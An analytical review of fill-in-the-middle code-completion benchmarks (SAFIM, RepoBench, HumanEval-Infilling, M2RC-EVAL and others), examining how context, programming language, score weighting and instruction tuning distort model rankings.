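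These prompts also contain less of the current file, so the table doesn't show whether StarCoder lost points because of the added code or the missing lines. The comparison is cleaner for lines that can be completed without code from other files. For these, one condition used only the short extract from the current file, and another added random code up to the limit. In Java, the random code lowered StarCoder's exact match from 43.4% to 36.8%, while Codex stayed at 55.9%. In Python, StarCoder fell from 46.7% to 43.5% and Codex again hardly changed. Both conditions included the same necessary code and nothing had to be cut, so StarCoder evidently used the longer input less well.

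This evidence is limited because Liu and colleagues drew the random code only once and ran StarCoder in a compressed form that may have behaved differently from the original.

RepoBench also has separate sets of shorter and longer prompts, with limits of 1,925 and 7,685 tokens. StarCoder's exact match in Java was 37.4% on the shorter set and 28.4% on the longer one. Length may not explain the whole drop, because Liu and colleagues warn that longer prompts may come with harder lines to complete. Codex, tested on the same lines, fell only from 43.1% to 40.5%. If its drop reflects the difficulty of the lines, poor use of long input is a plausible explanation for the remaining 6 or so of StarCoder's 9 points.

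More recent research also suggests that relevance matters more than quantity. *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion* (2025) studied FIM completion with ten retrieved pieces of code, totaling more than 1,500 tokens. Few of the pieces were relevant to the gap, and filtering out nearly 80% of the retrieved text did not lower performance. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026) found that models could do better with a compressed representation of the context than with the full text.

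*Beyond More Context* (Yusuf, 2025) reports that the amount of context and the order of the files affected results in a competition organized around JetBrains' completion baselines. Retrieving small pieces of code improved Python results by 6% over the best whole-file method and by 16% over no extra context. So two benchmarks with the same project and token limit can still provide context that differs greatly in usefulness.

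Retrieved code can also be out of date. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) notes that studies generally evaluate completion on a single snapshot of a project. An editor's search index may still list a function under its old name a minute after the programmer renamed it, and testing on a single snapshot doesn't measure how that affects a model's completions.

### Unfinished functions near the gap

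Surrounding code can also affect whether a model tries to fill the gap at all. *Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) examined placeholders such as `# Your code here`, which are common in programming exercises. A file with several unfinished functions looks like an exercise sheet, where the next function is usually unfinished too.

For their FIM experiment, they removed the body of each of the 164 HumanEval functions and kept the header and description. In one condition, an unfinished function stood below the gap. One of the three functions they used for this happened to be a vowel counter:

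```
def count_vowels(text):
    # Your code here
    pass
```

The original also has a short description with examples. The team recorded only the first line that a model wrote, and counted the gap as unfilled if that line was a placeholder comment or a statement such as `pass`, or if the model wrote nothing. The table shows how often this happened, with ranges covering the three unfinished functions.

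| Model | No other function | Unfinished function below | Finished function below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1.2% | 27.4–49.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 8.5% | 97.6–98.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.2% | 62.8–67.1% | 0.0% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 36.0% | 61.6–80.5% | 7.5% |

Each row used the same gap, description and model. With an unfinished function below, the 3B model left about 98% of the gaps unfilled, against 8.5% with no other function. The effect didn't consistently grow or shrink with model size. The 7B model was affected less than the 3B model but more than the 1.5B model. The experiment shows that the 3B model continued the pattern in the file, but a benchmark that counted these outputs as ordinary failures would suggest that it could write almost none of the functions.

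The FIM experiment did not test whether the models could have written correct code, but the same paper has some evidence on this from left-to-right completion. Given an ordinary HumanEval prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B started 34.8% of functions with a placeholder comment. When the researchers blocked such comments, its pass@1 rose from 42.7% to 50.0%, so the model could solve some of the problems it had skipped, but not most of them. Of 59 problems that it left unfilled, it solved 10 at least half the time once a finished function appeared above the gap. An unfilled gap is therefore only weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, and it doesn't suggest that the model can.

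Unfinished functions also affect completions in real projects, but the effect is smaller. The team gave models Python files from GitHub, cutting each file off at a function whose real body was working code. The typical model wrongly left that function unfilled 7.1% of the time when the file contained an earlier unfinished function, and 0.5% of the time otherwise. This behavior is understandable because unfinished functions tend to occur together in these files, but it doesn't help a programmer who has asked for code.

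HumanEval-Infilling shows a model one function at a time, so its prompts rarely contain this cue. Prompts taken from whole projects may contain it often. Benchmark developers could count placeholders and empty completions separately from wrong code, which would at least show when a low score has this cause. Adding a finished function to every prompt is not a good solution. Across 20 models, it led the models to solve 78 of the 505 HumanEval tasks they had left unfilled, but made them fail 246 that they had previously filled in correctly.

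### How to test the effect of context

Comparing short tasks with long ones mixes up length and difficulty. A sound test uses the same gaps several times and changes only the context. For the line with `is_vowel`, it could use four prompts:

| Prompt | Definition of `is_vowel` included? | Unrelated code included? |
|---|---|---|
| Short, incomplete | No | No |
| Short, complete | Yes | No |
| Long, incomplete | No | Yes |
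| Long, complete | Yes | Yes |

If adding the definition to the short prompt raises the score, the missing definition was lowering it. If the model does worse with the long complete prompt than with the short complete one, it uses long input poorly. All four prompts have to fit in the context window of every model compared, so that none is truncated. The effect of truncation needs a separate test, which cuts the same prompts from different sides.

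*Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of completion in the programming language Pharo, uses much of this design. It presents 2,185 gaps with each of four kinds of context. One is the function alone, and another adds the other functions changed in the same commit. The team dropped a gap if any of its four contexts exceeded 8,000 tokens, so every condition uses the same gaps. But this also removes the cases with the most context, where problems with length are most likely.

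Using the same gaps also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose that a longer context fixes $g$ of $n$ completions and breaks $l$ others. The score changes by $(g-l)/n$, and if the gaps are independent, the standard error of this change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}.$$

If changing the context fixes 60 of 1,000 completions and breaks 40, the score rises by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. Testing the two contexts on different sets of 1,000 gaps, with scores near 50%, would raise the standard error to about 2.2 points, making a 2-point gain indistinguishable from chance. Gaps from the same file are not independent, so the true standard error is somewhat larger in both cases.

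Some completions will change even if the context doesn't. For example, the open models tested in SAFIM choose tokens with some randomness. Running each prompt several times shows how many completions change by chance. Repeated runs add little if the model always picks the most probable token, but the test should still use several random selections of unrelated code, because any one of them may happen to contain an unfinished function or a useful example.

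A benchmark should include tests at the context length an editor would actually send, which is often far below a model's maximum because suggestions have to appear quickly.

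## Why can scores in different programming languages not be compared directly?

SAFIM's C# programs are about twice as long as its programs in other languages, so they can exceed a small context window. But long code may be easier to complete. Gong and colleagues report that models succeed more often in Java and C# than in C++ and Python. They suggest this is because Java and C# programmers write more code and use longer names, which makes the patterns more predictable. If so, a model that scores 75% in Java and 66% in C++ isn't necessarily better at Java, because the Java gaps may be easier to fill.

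The paper gives these figures for the four languages, where "names" are those of variables, functions and classes:

| Language | Tasks | Code around the gap (average) | Missing code (average) | Names (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 9,901 | 3,026 bytes | 44 bytes | 2.73 bytes |
| C++ | 1,736 | 2,962 bytes | 27 bytes | 3.65 bytes |
| Java | 4,999 | 3,454 bytes | 44 bytes | 4.14 bytes |
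| C# | 1,084 | 6,675 bytes | 42 bytes | 5.79 bytes |

The missing code is not longer in Java and C# than in the language listed as Python, so any advantage models have in Java and C# must come mainly from the surrounding code. Java and C# programs usually state each variable's type, and a name like `vowelCount` gives a model more information than `c`.

When a language needs more tokens to fill the same gap, each token can be easier to predict without the whole gap being easier to complete. The missing condition in the vowel counter is `letter in "aeiou"` in Python and could be `"aeiou".indexOf(letter) >= 0` in Java. Suppose a model gives each of five Python tokens a probability of 0.9 and each of ten Java tokens a probability of 0.95. The loss per token is then about half as large in Java, but the chance of writing the whole condition is about the same, at 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 in Python and 0.95¹⁰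 ≈ 0.60 in Java.

### Does verbosity explain SAFIM's scores?

The next table shows SAFIM scores by language for seven models, none of them current.

| Model | C++ | Python | Java | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 16B | 35.5% | 20.7% | 46.5% | 30.2% |
| InCoder 6B | 26.2% | 40.5% | 41.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4 | 49.4% | 42.7% | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| Code Llama 13B | 45.8% | 52.5% | 60.2% | 64.7% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 52.0% | 59.5% | 63.9% | 54.7% |
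| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 65.8% | 72.5% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 61.1% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder 33B fits the explanation well, since its two best scores are in Java and C#. Java is also the best language for 20 of the 23 models in the paper. But by the same explanation, models should score at least as well in C# as in Java, because C# has the longest programs and names. Only three models score highest in C#, and only ten of the 23 score higher in C# than in both C++ and Python. StarCoder scores almost 5 points lower in C# than in Python.

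WizardCoder 33B is a version of DeepSeek-Coder 33B trained further on examples generated by another language model. On SAFIM, it scores 4 to 5 points lower than the original model in C++, Java and Python, but 19.7 points lower in C#. A difference in coding style can't explain the larger drop in C#, because both models filled the same gaps, surrounded by the same long names. Part of the drop may come from a few API calls, which make up a third of each language's score even though there are only 310 of them across all four languages.

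Gong and colleagues note that models rank in mostly the same order in every language, and DeepSeek-Coder 33B comes first in all four, but some lower-ranked models switch places. CodeGen 16B beats InCoder 6B by 9 points in C++ but loses to it by 20 in Python. StarCoder beats Code Llama 13B by 7 points in Python but loses to it by 10 in C#. GPT-4 and StarCoder are within 3 points of each other in every language except Python, where StarCoder leads by almost 17.

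### Is most of SAFIM in Python or C++?

Nearly all the benchmark's tasks come from Codeforces. The paper says that most contestants there use C++ and that the benchmark reflects this, but its table lists 9,901 tasks in Python and only 1,736 in C++. The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped the two labels.

DeepSeek-Coder 33B's scores support this. Its overall score is 69.0%, but it scored well above that in every language except C++, which suggests that C++ makes up a large share of the overall score. Weighting its four language scores by the printed task counts gives an average of 72.7%. Swapping the Python and C++ counts gives 69.6%, which is much closer to the overall score. This check is rough because SAFIM averages over its three kinds of gap, and the mix of languages may differ between them. Swapping the counts gives a closer match for ten of the 15 models in the paper's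 main comparison, while the printed counts give a closer match for Code Llama 7B and the four CodeGen models.

If the labels are swapped, C++ has the shortest names, followed by Python, Java and C#. DeepSeek-Coder 33B's scores follow almost the same order, which supports the verbosity explanation. But the missing code would then average 27 bytes in Python and 44 in C++, so Python might be easier than C++ because the model has less to write.

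It would also mean that more than half of SAFIM's tasks are in C++ and fewer than a tenth in Python. The overall score would then be a poor guide for choosing a Python model. For example, CodeGen 16B beats InCoder 6B overall on algorithmic blocks and control-flow expressions, but InCoder's average score in Python is almost twice as high.

### Other differences between the languages

The amount of training data in each language, instead of coding style, could explain the differences in scores. A model trained on little C# will do badly in C#, however predictable the code is. This could also explain why C# results differ between models, since each model family has its own training data.

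The problems may also differ in difficulty between languages. SAFIM takes whatever solutions contestants submitted in each language, so the C# and C++ tasks come from different mixes of problems. Python programs usually run more slowly than C++ programs, so SAFIM's time limit probably removes more Python solutions to problems that need heavy computation.

SWE-bench, which tests coding agents on real software issues, has a similar problem. On its multilingual version, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, resolved 43% of the tasks. It did best in Rust and worst in C and C++. SWE-bench Multilingual warns that the tasks might be harder in some languages, and uses the number of lines changed in the real fix as a rough measure of difficulty.

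Scores also depend on who wrote the code. If few contestants use C#, a large share of its 1,084 tasks could come from a handful of them. Contest programmers often start from a personal template full of helper functions, which might partly explain why the C# programs are so long. The average would then reflect those contestants' habits more than the language.

Output formatting can also favor one language over another. Of the 23 models, 17 score higher in Python than in C++. The exceptions are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the four CodeGen models. For the GPT models, indentation may be part of the reason. If a chat model returns the right lines with the wrong indentation, it breaks a Python program but not a C++ one. Even after trimming, 22.9% of the programs with algorithmic blocks written by GPT-4 didn't run, compared with 9.5% for StarCoder. The paper doesn't separate these failures by language, so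 the indentation explanation remains a guess.

### Why translating the problems isn't enough

Using the same problems in every language is one way to remove differences in difficulty. The single-line version of HumanEval-Infilling does this for Python, Java and JavaScript, but the scores are still far apart. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model reproduced 81.1% of the missing lines exactly in Java, 77.5% in JavaScript and 61.1% in Python.

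A line of Java often contains less than a line of Python. Here is the body of the vowel counter in Java:

```
int total = 0;
for (char letter : word.toCharArray()) {
    if ("aeiou".indexOf(letter) >= 0) {
        total += 1;
    }
}
return total;
```

The Python version has five lines and the Java version has seven, two of which contain only a closing brace. A model that correctly fills three of the five Python lines scores 60%. If it fills the equivalent three lines in Java and also gets both braces right, it scores five out of seven, or 71%, even though it is no better at writing code to count vowels.

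Python programmers can fit more into a line than Java programmers usually do. A Python function that counts the vowels in a word could consist of the single line `return sum(c in "aeiou" for c in word)`, and if a benchmark removed that line, the model would have to write the whole algorithm. Java programmers would usually spread the same code over several lines, so removing one would leave most of the algorithm visible.

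Braces alone probably don't explain the 20-point difference between Java and Python. If two in seven Java lines were braces and StarCoder2 got all of them right, its score on the other lines would be about 73.5%, still 12 points higher than in Python. Another likely reason is that only the Java and JavaScript solutions came from a language model, and StarCoder2 may tend to make the same choices as that model. The Java and Python scores therefore measure different things, even though the programming problems are the same.

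### How punctuation makes code look predictable

Closing braces are part of a general problem in measuring how predictable code is. Earlier researchers had trained simple statistical models to guess each token from the few before it, and concluded that code is far more repetitive than English. *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (Rahman, 2018) repeated this work and found that much of the repetition came from the fixed syntax of the language. Syntax tokens, including separators such as semicolons and brackets, made up 59% of the tokens in a large collection of Java code. The second token was a separator in 40% of all pairs of neighboring tokens. A completion tool could therefore be right very often by suggesting punctuation, which saves a programmer almost no thought.

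Researchers who study English often remove punctuation and very common words before they measure repetition. Rahman similarly removed separators, keywords and operators from code, and found it less predictable than earlier studies had suggested. The result held in all seven programming languages tested. *Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019), the published version of this work, concludes that code without its syntax tokens is only slightly more predictable than general English. English discussions of programming on Stack Overflow were about as repetitive as code.

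They also found that calls to Java's standard libraries were considerably more predictable than English, because people open and close a file in much the same way in any project. So code in one language can look predictable because of its brackets or because of repeated library calls, but only the library calls have much to do with useful completion.

How much punctuation affects scores on a fill-in-the-middle (FIM) benchmark depends on how the benchmark chooses its gaps. A benchmark that uses every line can award points for a lone brace. SAFIM's control-flow gaps exclude the braces around a block, and completions of its algorithmic blocks have to pass unit tests, so punctuation is unlikely to explain much of Java's lead on SAFIM.

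### Comparing 18 languages

*M2RC-EVAL* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is designed to treat languages more equally. It has 500 test gaps in each of 18 languages, taken from GitHub projects with more than five stars and between 10 and 50 files. To make a gap, a program picks a random node of the syntax tree and removes its code, up to five lines. If the missing code has fewer than 20 characters, at least a fifth of them must be letters, which excludes gaps that contain only a brace.

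The team also fine-tuned models on 50,000 files in each language, taken from projects outside the benchmark. The table shows exact-match scores for the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder in seven of the languages. The original model saw only the current file, while the fine-tuned one also received code retrieved from the rest of the project.

| Language | Original model | Fine-tuned, with retrieved code |
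|---|---|---|
| Go | 29.4% | 48.8% |
| C++ | 23.2% | 54.4% |
| Java | 22.2% | 48.2% |
| Python | 21.8% | 41.6% |
| C# | 21.4% | 47.9% |
| Objective-C | 21.0% | 52.2% |
| HTML | 17.6% | 45.0% |

The first column doesn't show the pattern found on SAFIM, where the same model scored about 13 points higher in Java and C# than in C++. In that column, the scores for C++, Java, Python and C# are less than 2 points apart. With 500 gaps per language, that is smaller than the standard error of a difference between two of them, which is about 2.6 points.

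Equal fine-tuning changed the order of the languages. HTML, which ranked last of the 18 for the original model, overtook Python, which fell to last place. Objective-C rose from fourteenth to second. The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.4 across all the languages. The order therefore depends heavily on what a model has seen in training and in the prompt, though the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

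Fine-tuning on equal amounts of new data in each language did not make the scores equal, either. C++ still scored almost 13 points higher than Python, far more than chance would explain. The model had probably seen very different amounts of each language before fine-tuning, and the gaps it had to fill may also differ in difficulty between languages.

The benchmark's language scores are especially hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues discarded every test gap that DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B could fill exactly from the current file alone. If this small model could fill 40% of the candidate gaps in Java and 25% in Python, the filter would remove those gaps, and the benchmark would then take 500 of the remaining gaps in each language. The final scores would no longer show that Java was easier before filtering. This may be one reason the original model's scores are so close together.

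Syntax trees also differ between languages, so choosing nodes at random produces a different mix of gaps in each. The team sorted the gaps into 11 types and found that StarCoder did best on names and worst on constructs specific to one language. It also did better on gaps deep inside the tree than on those near the top. A language whose trees contain many small, deeply nested names will therefore get an easier set of gaps. Comparing scores for one type of gap at a time would help, but filling in a missing function name can still be a very different task in Go than in Haskell.

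### Can we match the lengths?

One could control for verbosity by comparing only programs of similar length. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) does this to study how code models represent different languages internally. It doesn't measure completion, but its data shows what length matching can and can't do.

One study collected working solutions to contest problems in 11 languages and kept the shortest one for each problem in each language. Their average length ranged from 279 characters in Python to 1,705 in Rust. The study compared models' internal representations of code with those of the English problem descriptions. In one model, a language's similarity to English had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the length of its programs, so the apparent differences between languages could have been mostly due to length.

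Diera and colleagues therefore limited this part of the study to solutions of 200 to 800 characters. The table shows the effect on five of the languages.

| Language | Average, all solutions | Share kept | Average, kept solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 279 characters | 38% | 384 characters |
| C++ | 364 characters | 75% | 371 characters |
| Java | 825 characters | 67% | 500 characters |
| C# | 1,438 characters | 45% | 525 characters |
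| Rust | 1,705 characters | 23% | 596 characters |

After filtering, the longest average program length for any language is 1.6 times the shortest, down from six times. But the kept programs are longer than usual for Python and much shorter than usual for Rust, and Diera and colleagues say that their conclusions apply only to code in this length range.

Matching programs by length could introduce a new bias into a completion benchmark. A 500-character program is short by Java standards, so it probably solves a simple problem, while a Python program of the same length probably does more. The benchmark might then compare easy problems in Java with harder ones in Python, giving Java an advantage unrelated to its style. Matching programs by the problem they solve would instead leave their lengths unequal.

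### Comparisons that do work

Two models can be compared within one language because they fill the same gaps. DeepSeek-Coder 33B beats StarCoder on SAFIM by 14 points in C++, 11 in Java, 13 in Python and 20 in C#. Each lead is a fair result for that language's part of the benchmark, but the larger lead in C# doesn't show that C# is DeepSeek-Coder's best language. The lead may be larger there because StarCoder is weak in C#.

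To test whether a model is better at Java than at Python, a benchmark would need matching programs as well as matching problems. Programmers could write the same algorithm in both languages and remove the part that does the same job, such as the test for a vowel. Scoring both versions with the same unit tests would avoid counting lines or rewarding one author's wording. It would also help if several programmers wrote each version, some concisely and some with long names. If a model did better on the wordy Python than on the concise Python, style would be affecting its score even within a single language.

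## How are the scores used to rank models, and do the rankings hold?

Developers publish fill-in-the-middle (FIM) scores mainly to show that a new model beats older ones. They also use the scores to decide how large a model an editor needs. Occasionally, a score reveals a training fault that other tests miss.

The bug that kept the FIM rate too low in StarCoder2's 15-billion-parameter version is an example. In 2024, the developers tested three sizes on single missing lines, using exact match, and on ordinary left-to-right HumanEval:

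| StarCoder2 model | Missing lines, Java | Missing lines, JavaScript | Missing lines, Python | HumanEval (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 75.0% | 73.0% | 59.1% | 31.7% |
| 7B | 81.1% | 77.5% | 61.1% | 35.4% |
| 15B | 60.5% | 54.7% | 48.4% | 46.3% |

The 15B model was the worst of the three at filling in missing lines in every language. It scored 13 to 23 points below the 7B model, and also below StarCoderBase, an older model of about the same size. Yet it was the best of the three on HumanEval, data-science problems, and next-line prediction in whole projects. Those tests don't involve filling gaps, so they didn't reveal the bug, and anyone choosing by HumanEval would have picked the model that was worst at filling in missing lines.

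A difference of 20 points is hard to misread. Most published comparisons turn on much smaller ones.

### Which benchmarks do recent reports use?

Erfanian and colleagues name HumanEval-Infilling, SAFIM and CrossCodeEval as the dominant FIM benchmarks. (They also write that none of the three runs the completed code, which is wrong for the first two.)

HumanEval-Infilling is still used partly because older models already have scores on it. *DreamOn* used it to compare diffusion language models with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Seed-Coder 8B, and added the Python part of the missing-line test that StarCoder2's developers had used. In September 2026, *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* used the same two benchmarks. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* acknowledges HumanEval-Infilling's limitations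 but uses it because it is popular.

Reports on general coding models now lead with results other than FIM scores. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) opens with SWE-bench and other agent benchmarks, although the model was also trained on FIM in two formats. One puts marker tokens inside a chat message, and the other uses search-and-replace blocks. Search-and-replace worked better with the same amount of training, so the team supplies a small server program that converts search-and-replace answers into the form an autocomplete tool expects.

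The broadest recent set of FIM scores comes from a January 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who developed search-and-replace prompts and tested more than 20 models. None of these models is still current. The table shows six of them. The two base models were prompted with marker tokens, and the other four were given search-and-replace prompts. The ExecRepoBench benchmark runs tests on completions in whole projects.

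| Model | SAFIM | ExecRepoBench (pass@1) | CrossCodeEval (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.6% | 36.5% | 61.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 67.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 73.8% | 79.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (base) | 70.0% | 25.7% | 57.1% |
| o3-mini | 69.7% | 57.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct | 54.4% | 46.0% | 44.4% |

The models' order changes from benchmark to benchmark. DeepSeek-V3-Base ranks first on SAFIM but fifth on ExecRepoBench. Much of that difference is probably due to the prompt, since the chat version of the same model scored 61.8% on ExecRepoBench with a search-and-replace prompt and 35.6% with a written request.

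The two models at the bottom of the table both received search-and-replace prompts, but their ranking depends on the benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini beats Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct on both benchmarks that run tests, by 15 points on SAFIM and 11 on ExecRepoBench. It loses on all three that compare text with a reference completion, including by 17 points on CrossCodeEval. It may simply be more likely to write correct code that differs from the reference. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning models are good at short algorithmic tasks but struggle with long context from a project. However, o3-mini wins on ExecRepoBench even though that benchmark also takes its context from projects, with up to 32,000 tokens per prompt.

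The same paper presents a near-tie as a win for the team's own model. It says that SRI-Coder 32B surpasses the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on all five benchmarks, but SRI-Coder scores lower in every SAFIM category. The paper gives SRI-Coder's SAFIM average as 69.9%, but the model's four category scores average 68.9%, against 70.0% for the base model.

### When one API call counts as much as 28 algorithmic blocks

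Zhang and colleagues averaged four SAFIM scores, including one for the newer set of algorithmic blocks, while SAFIM's developers, Gong and colleagues, averaged three. Averaging three scores would give the base Qwen model 71.6% instead of 70.0%.

Even the original rule has a large effect on the ranking. Each category contributes a third of the average, so one of the 310 API calls counts as much as 28 algorithmic blocks. The table shows some of the original scores, and its last column gives the average with every task weighted equally.

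| Model | Algorithmic blocks | Control flow | API calls | Categories equal | Tasks equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 71.1% | 75.2% | 69.0% | 66.1% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 44.1% | 54.5% | 68.1% | 55.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4 | 42.1% | 55.2% | 62.6% | 53.3% | 48.8% |
| Code Llama 13B | 41.4% | 57.2% | 59.7% | 52.8% | 49.4% |
| InCoder 6B | 25.2% | 28.2% | 48.1% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
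| CodeGen 16B | 25.9% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

If every individual task counts the same, StarCoder's lead over GPT-4 shrinks from 2.2 points to less than one. About four-fifths of the original lead comes from API calls, where StarCoder got 211 right and GPT-4 got 194. The same change in weighting puts GPT-4 just behind Code Llama 13B and moves InCoder 6B from nearly 3 points above CodeGen 16B to nearly 4 below it.

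Seventeen API calls are not much to base a ranking on. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 310 tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points for StarCoder's score and 2.7 for GPT-4's. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 3.8 points, and StarCoder's 5.5-point lead would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

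Both models filled the same gaps, so their errors are not independent. Whether the lead is meaningful depends on how many gaps only one of the two models filled correctly. If there were 73 or fewer, the lead would be at least two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. The paper's main results don't include this number.

Larger test sets reduce variance, as *Mellum* (2025), the report on JetBrains' completion model, notes. Two of SAFIM's categories are large, but averaging by category brings back much of the variance because a third of the API-call error goes into the overall score. StarCoder's 2.2-point lead over GPT-4 therefore has a standard error of about 1.3 points, again assuming independent errors. Counting every task equally reduces the standard error to about half a point, but also reduces the lead to 0.7 points. Either way, the two models are close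 to a tie, and GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it was tested with fewer prompt formats.

There is no correct set of weights for the categories. Weighting by number of examples in SAFIM would give API calls less than 2% of the score, which would be odd because programmers call libraries all the time. A programmer who mostly writes code around libraries would do better to look at the API column and allow for its margin of error. DeepSeek-Coder 33B is first in every category, so its position doesn't depend on the weights.

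### Does training matter more than size?

Gong and colleagues conclude from the ranking that training method and data quality often matter more than the number of parameters. They note that StarCoder matched GPT-4, which they list at more than 220 billion parameters, and that the weakest Code Llama model beat the strongest CodeGen model by 14 points. The three Code Llama models, by comparison, differed by at most 7.8 points.

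The paper's best evidence comes from comparing two Code Llama models. The 34B model, which was not trained on FIM, scored 49.7%, about 3 points below the 13B model, which was. The models are otherwise closely related, so FIM training probably helped more here than 21 billion extra parameters.

The Code Llama family is a poor measure of how much size matters, because its largest model lacks FIM training. In the DeepSeek-Coder family, where all three sizes had that training, the average score rises from 52.6% at 1.3 billion parameters to 69.0% at 33 billion. That 16-point gain is larger than the 14-point difference between families that the paper emphasizes.

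A newer family shows an even larger effect of size. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, tested the Qwen2.5-Coder base models:

| Qwen2.5-Coder base model | SAFIM | HumanEval-Infilling, single-line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 39.6% | 43.4% |
| 7B | 48.0% | 71.0% |
| 14B | 62.9% | 73.3% |
| 32B | 69.7% | 73.0% |

(Chang and colleagues seem to count every SAFIM task equally. Doing the same with the category scores that Zhang and colleagues measured for the 32B model also gives 69.7%.)

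These scores matter to a team choosing a model for an editor, where suggestions have to appear quickly. JetBrains kept Mellum to 4 billion parameters for this reason. Scores on HumanEval-Infilling plateau near 73%, which suggests little benefit in going beyond 7B, but on SAFIM the 32B model scores almost 22 points higher than the 7B. The 32B model that Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned for infilling passed 94.8% of gaps of the same kind as those in HumanEval-Infilling, so the plateau doesn't mean that the remaining gaps are too hard. The larger models may be losing points because they don't stop in the right place, which would hide their greater ability.

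Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between model families were not controlled experiments, because the families also differed in training methods and data. They call for tests that train models under the same conditions. The same limitation applies to their explanations of individual results. For example, they attribute Code Llama's relatively good control-flow scores to training data checked by running the code. But Code Llama's developers used that data for instruction tuning, so it can't explain the scores if SAFIM tested the base models.

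They also claim that FIM training improves left-to-right completion, because StarCoder scored 29.3% with only the prefix and CodeGen 16B scored 24.6%. The matched models that Gong and colleagues trained in 2025 showed no such advantage. The results confirmed that the training method can change FIM scores when size and data stay the same, but not that method matters more than size.

### What instruction tuning does to the ranking

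Chang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four Qwen2.5-Coder and three DeepSeek-Coder models. Both versions received marker tokens for the infilling tasks. The next table shows Qwen2.5-Coder's scores before and after tuning. ClassEval-Infilling removes single lines from 100 hand-written Python classes and scores completions by exact match. BigCodeBench gives the model a description and the start of a function, and the model completes the function from left to right.

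| Size | SAFIM | HumanEval-Infilling | ClassEval-Infilling | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 39.6 → 40.2% | 43.4 → 61.9% | 74.9 → 67.4% | 26.2 → 29.6% |
| 7B | 48.0 → 46.4% | 71.0 → 61.9% | 79.9 → 74.9% | 39.7 → 46.5% |
| 14B | 62.9 → 55.3% | 73.3 → 54.9% | 82.5 → 78.8% | 51.8 → 57.5% |
| 32B | 69.7 → 57.4% | 73.0 → 70.3% | 84.2 → 80.1% | 54.6 → 59.9% |

Tuning improved every model on BigCodeBench and made the three larger models worse on every infilling benchmark. The 32B model lost 12 points on SAFIM and gained 5 on BigCodeBench. The 1.5B model gained almost 19 points on HumanEval-Infilling but lost more than 7 on ClassEval-Infilling, and its small gain on SAFIM could be due to chance. Chang and colleagues suggest that the 1.5B model may have memorized HumanEval, though they couldn't check its training data.

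Tuning also changes the order of the models. On HumanEval-Infilling, the 14B model has the highest score before tuning and the lowest afterward, when even the 1.5B model scores 7 points higher. A ranking of base models therefore does not reliably predict the ranking of their tuned versions.

DeepSeek-Coder's results are more extreme. On SAFIM, tuning lowered the 6.7B model from 60.3% to 23.6% and the 33B model from 64.3% to 11.0%. Yet the 33B model did about as well as before on single lines, scoring 70.6% on HumanEval-Infilling and 79.5% on ClassEval-Infilling, so its SAFIM drop probably doesn't mean that it lost most of its ability to fill gaps in contest programs.

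### Lost ability or surplus text?

A tuned model may write the right code and then continue with an explanation or another function. To see how common this was, two of the researchers sorted 50 failed completions from each of several models by hand. They did this for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Multiplying the shares they found by each model's failure rate gives a rough picture of all the tasks:

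| Model and benchmark | Passed | Failed with surplus code | Failed with wrong or incomplete code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, SAFIM, base | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, SAFIM, tuned | 24% | 44% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, HumanEval-Infilling, base | 71% | 3% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, HumanEval-Infilling, tuned | 62% | 18% | 20% |

In both cases, surplus code accounts for the whole drop, and wrong code becomes slightly less common. The samples of 50 are small, and the surplus code may hide other errors. But even if surplus code made up only 44% of the tuned DeepSeek model's failures, rather than the 58% in the sample, it would still account for about 80% of the drop.

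The result is different on ClassEval-Infilling, where nearly all the failures, both before and after tuning, were mismatches with the reference line. Surplus code therefore explains little of Qwen's 5-point loss there. Because the benchmark uses exact match, some of the mismatched lines may still work. Tuning could have changed the model's coding style without making its code worse.

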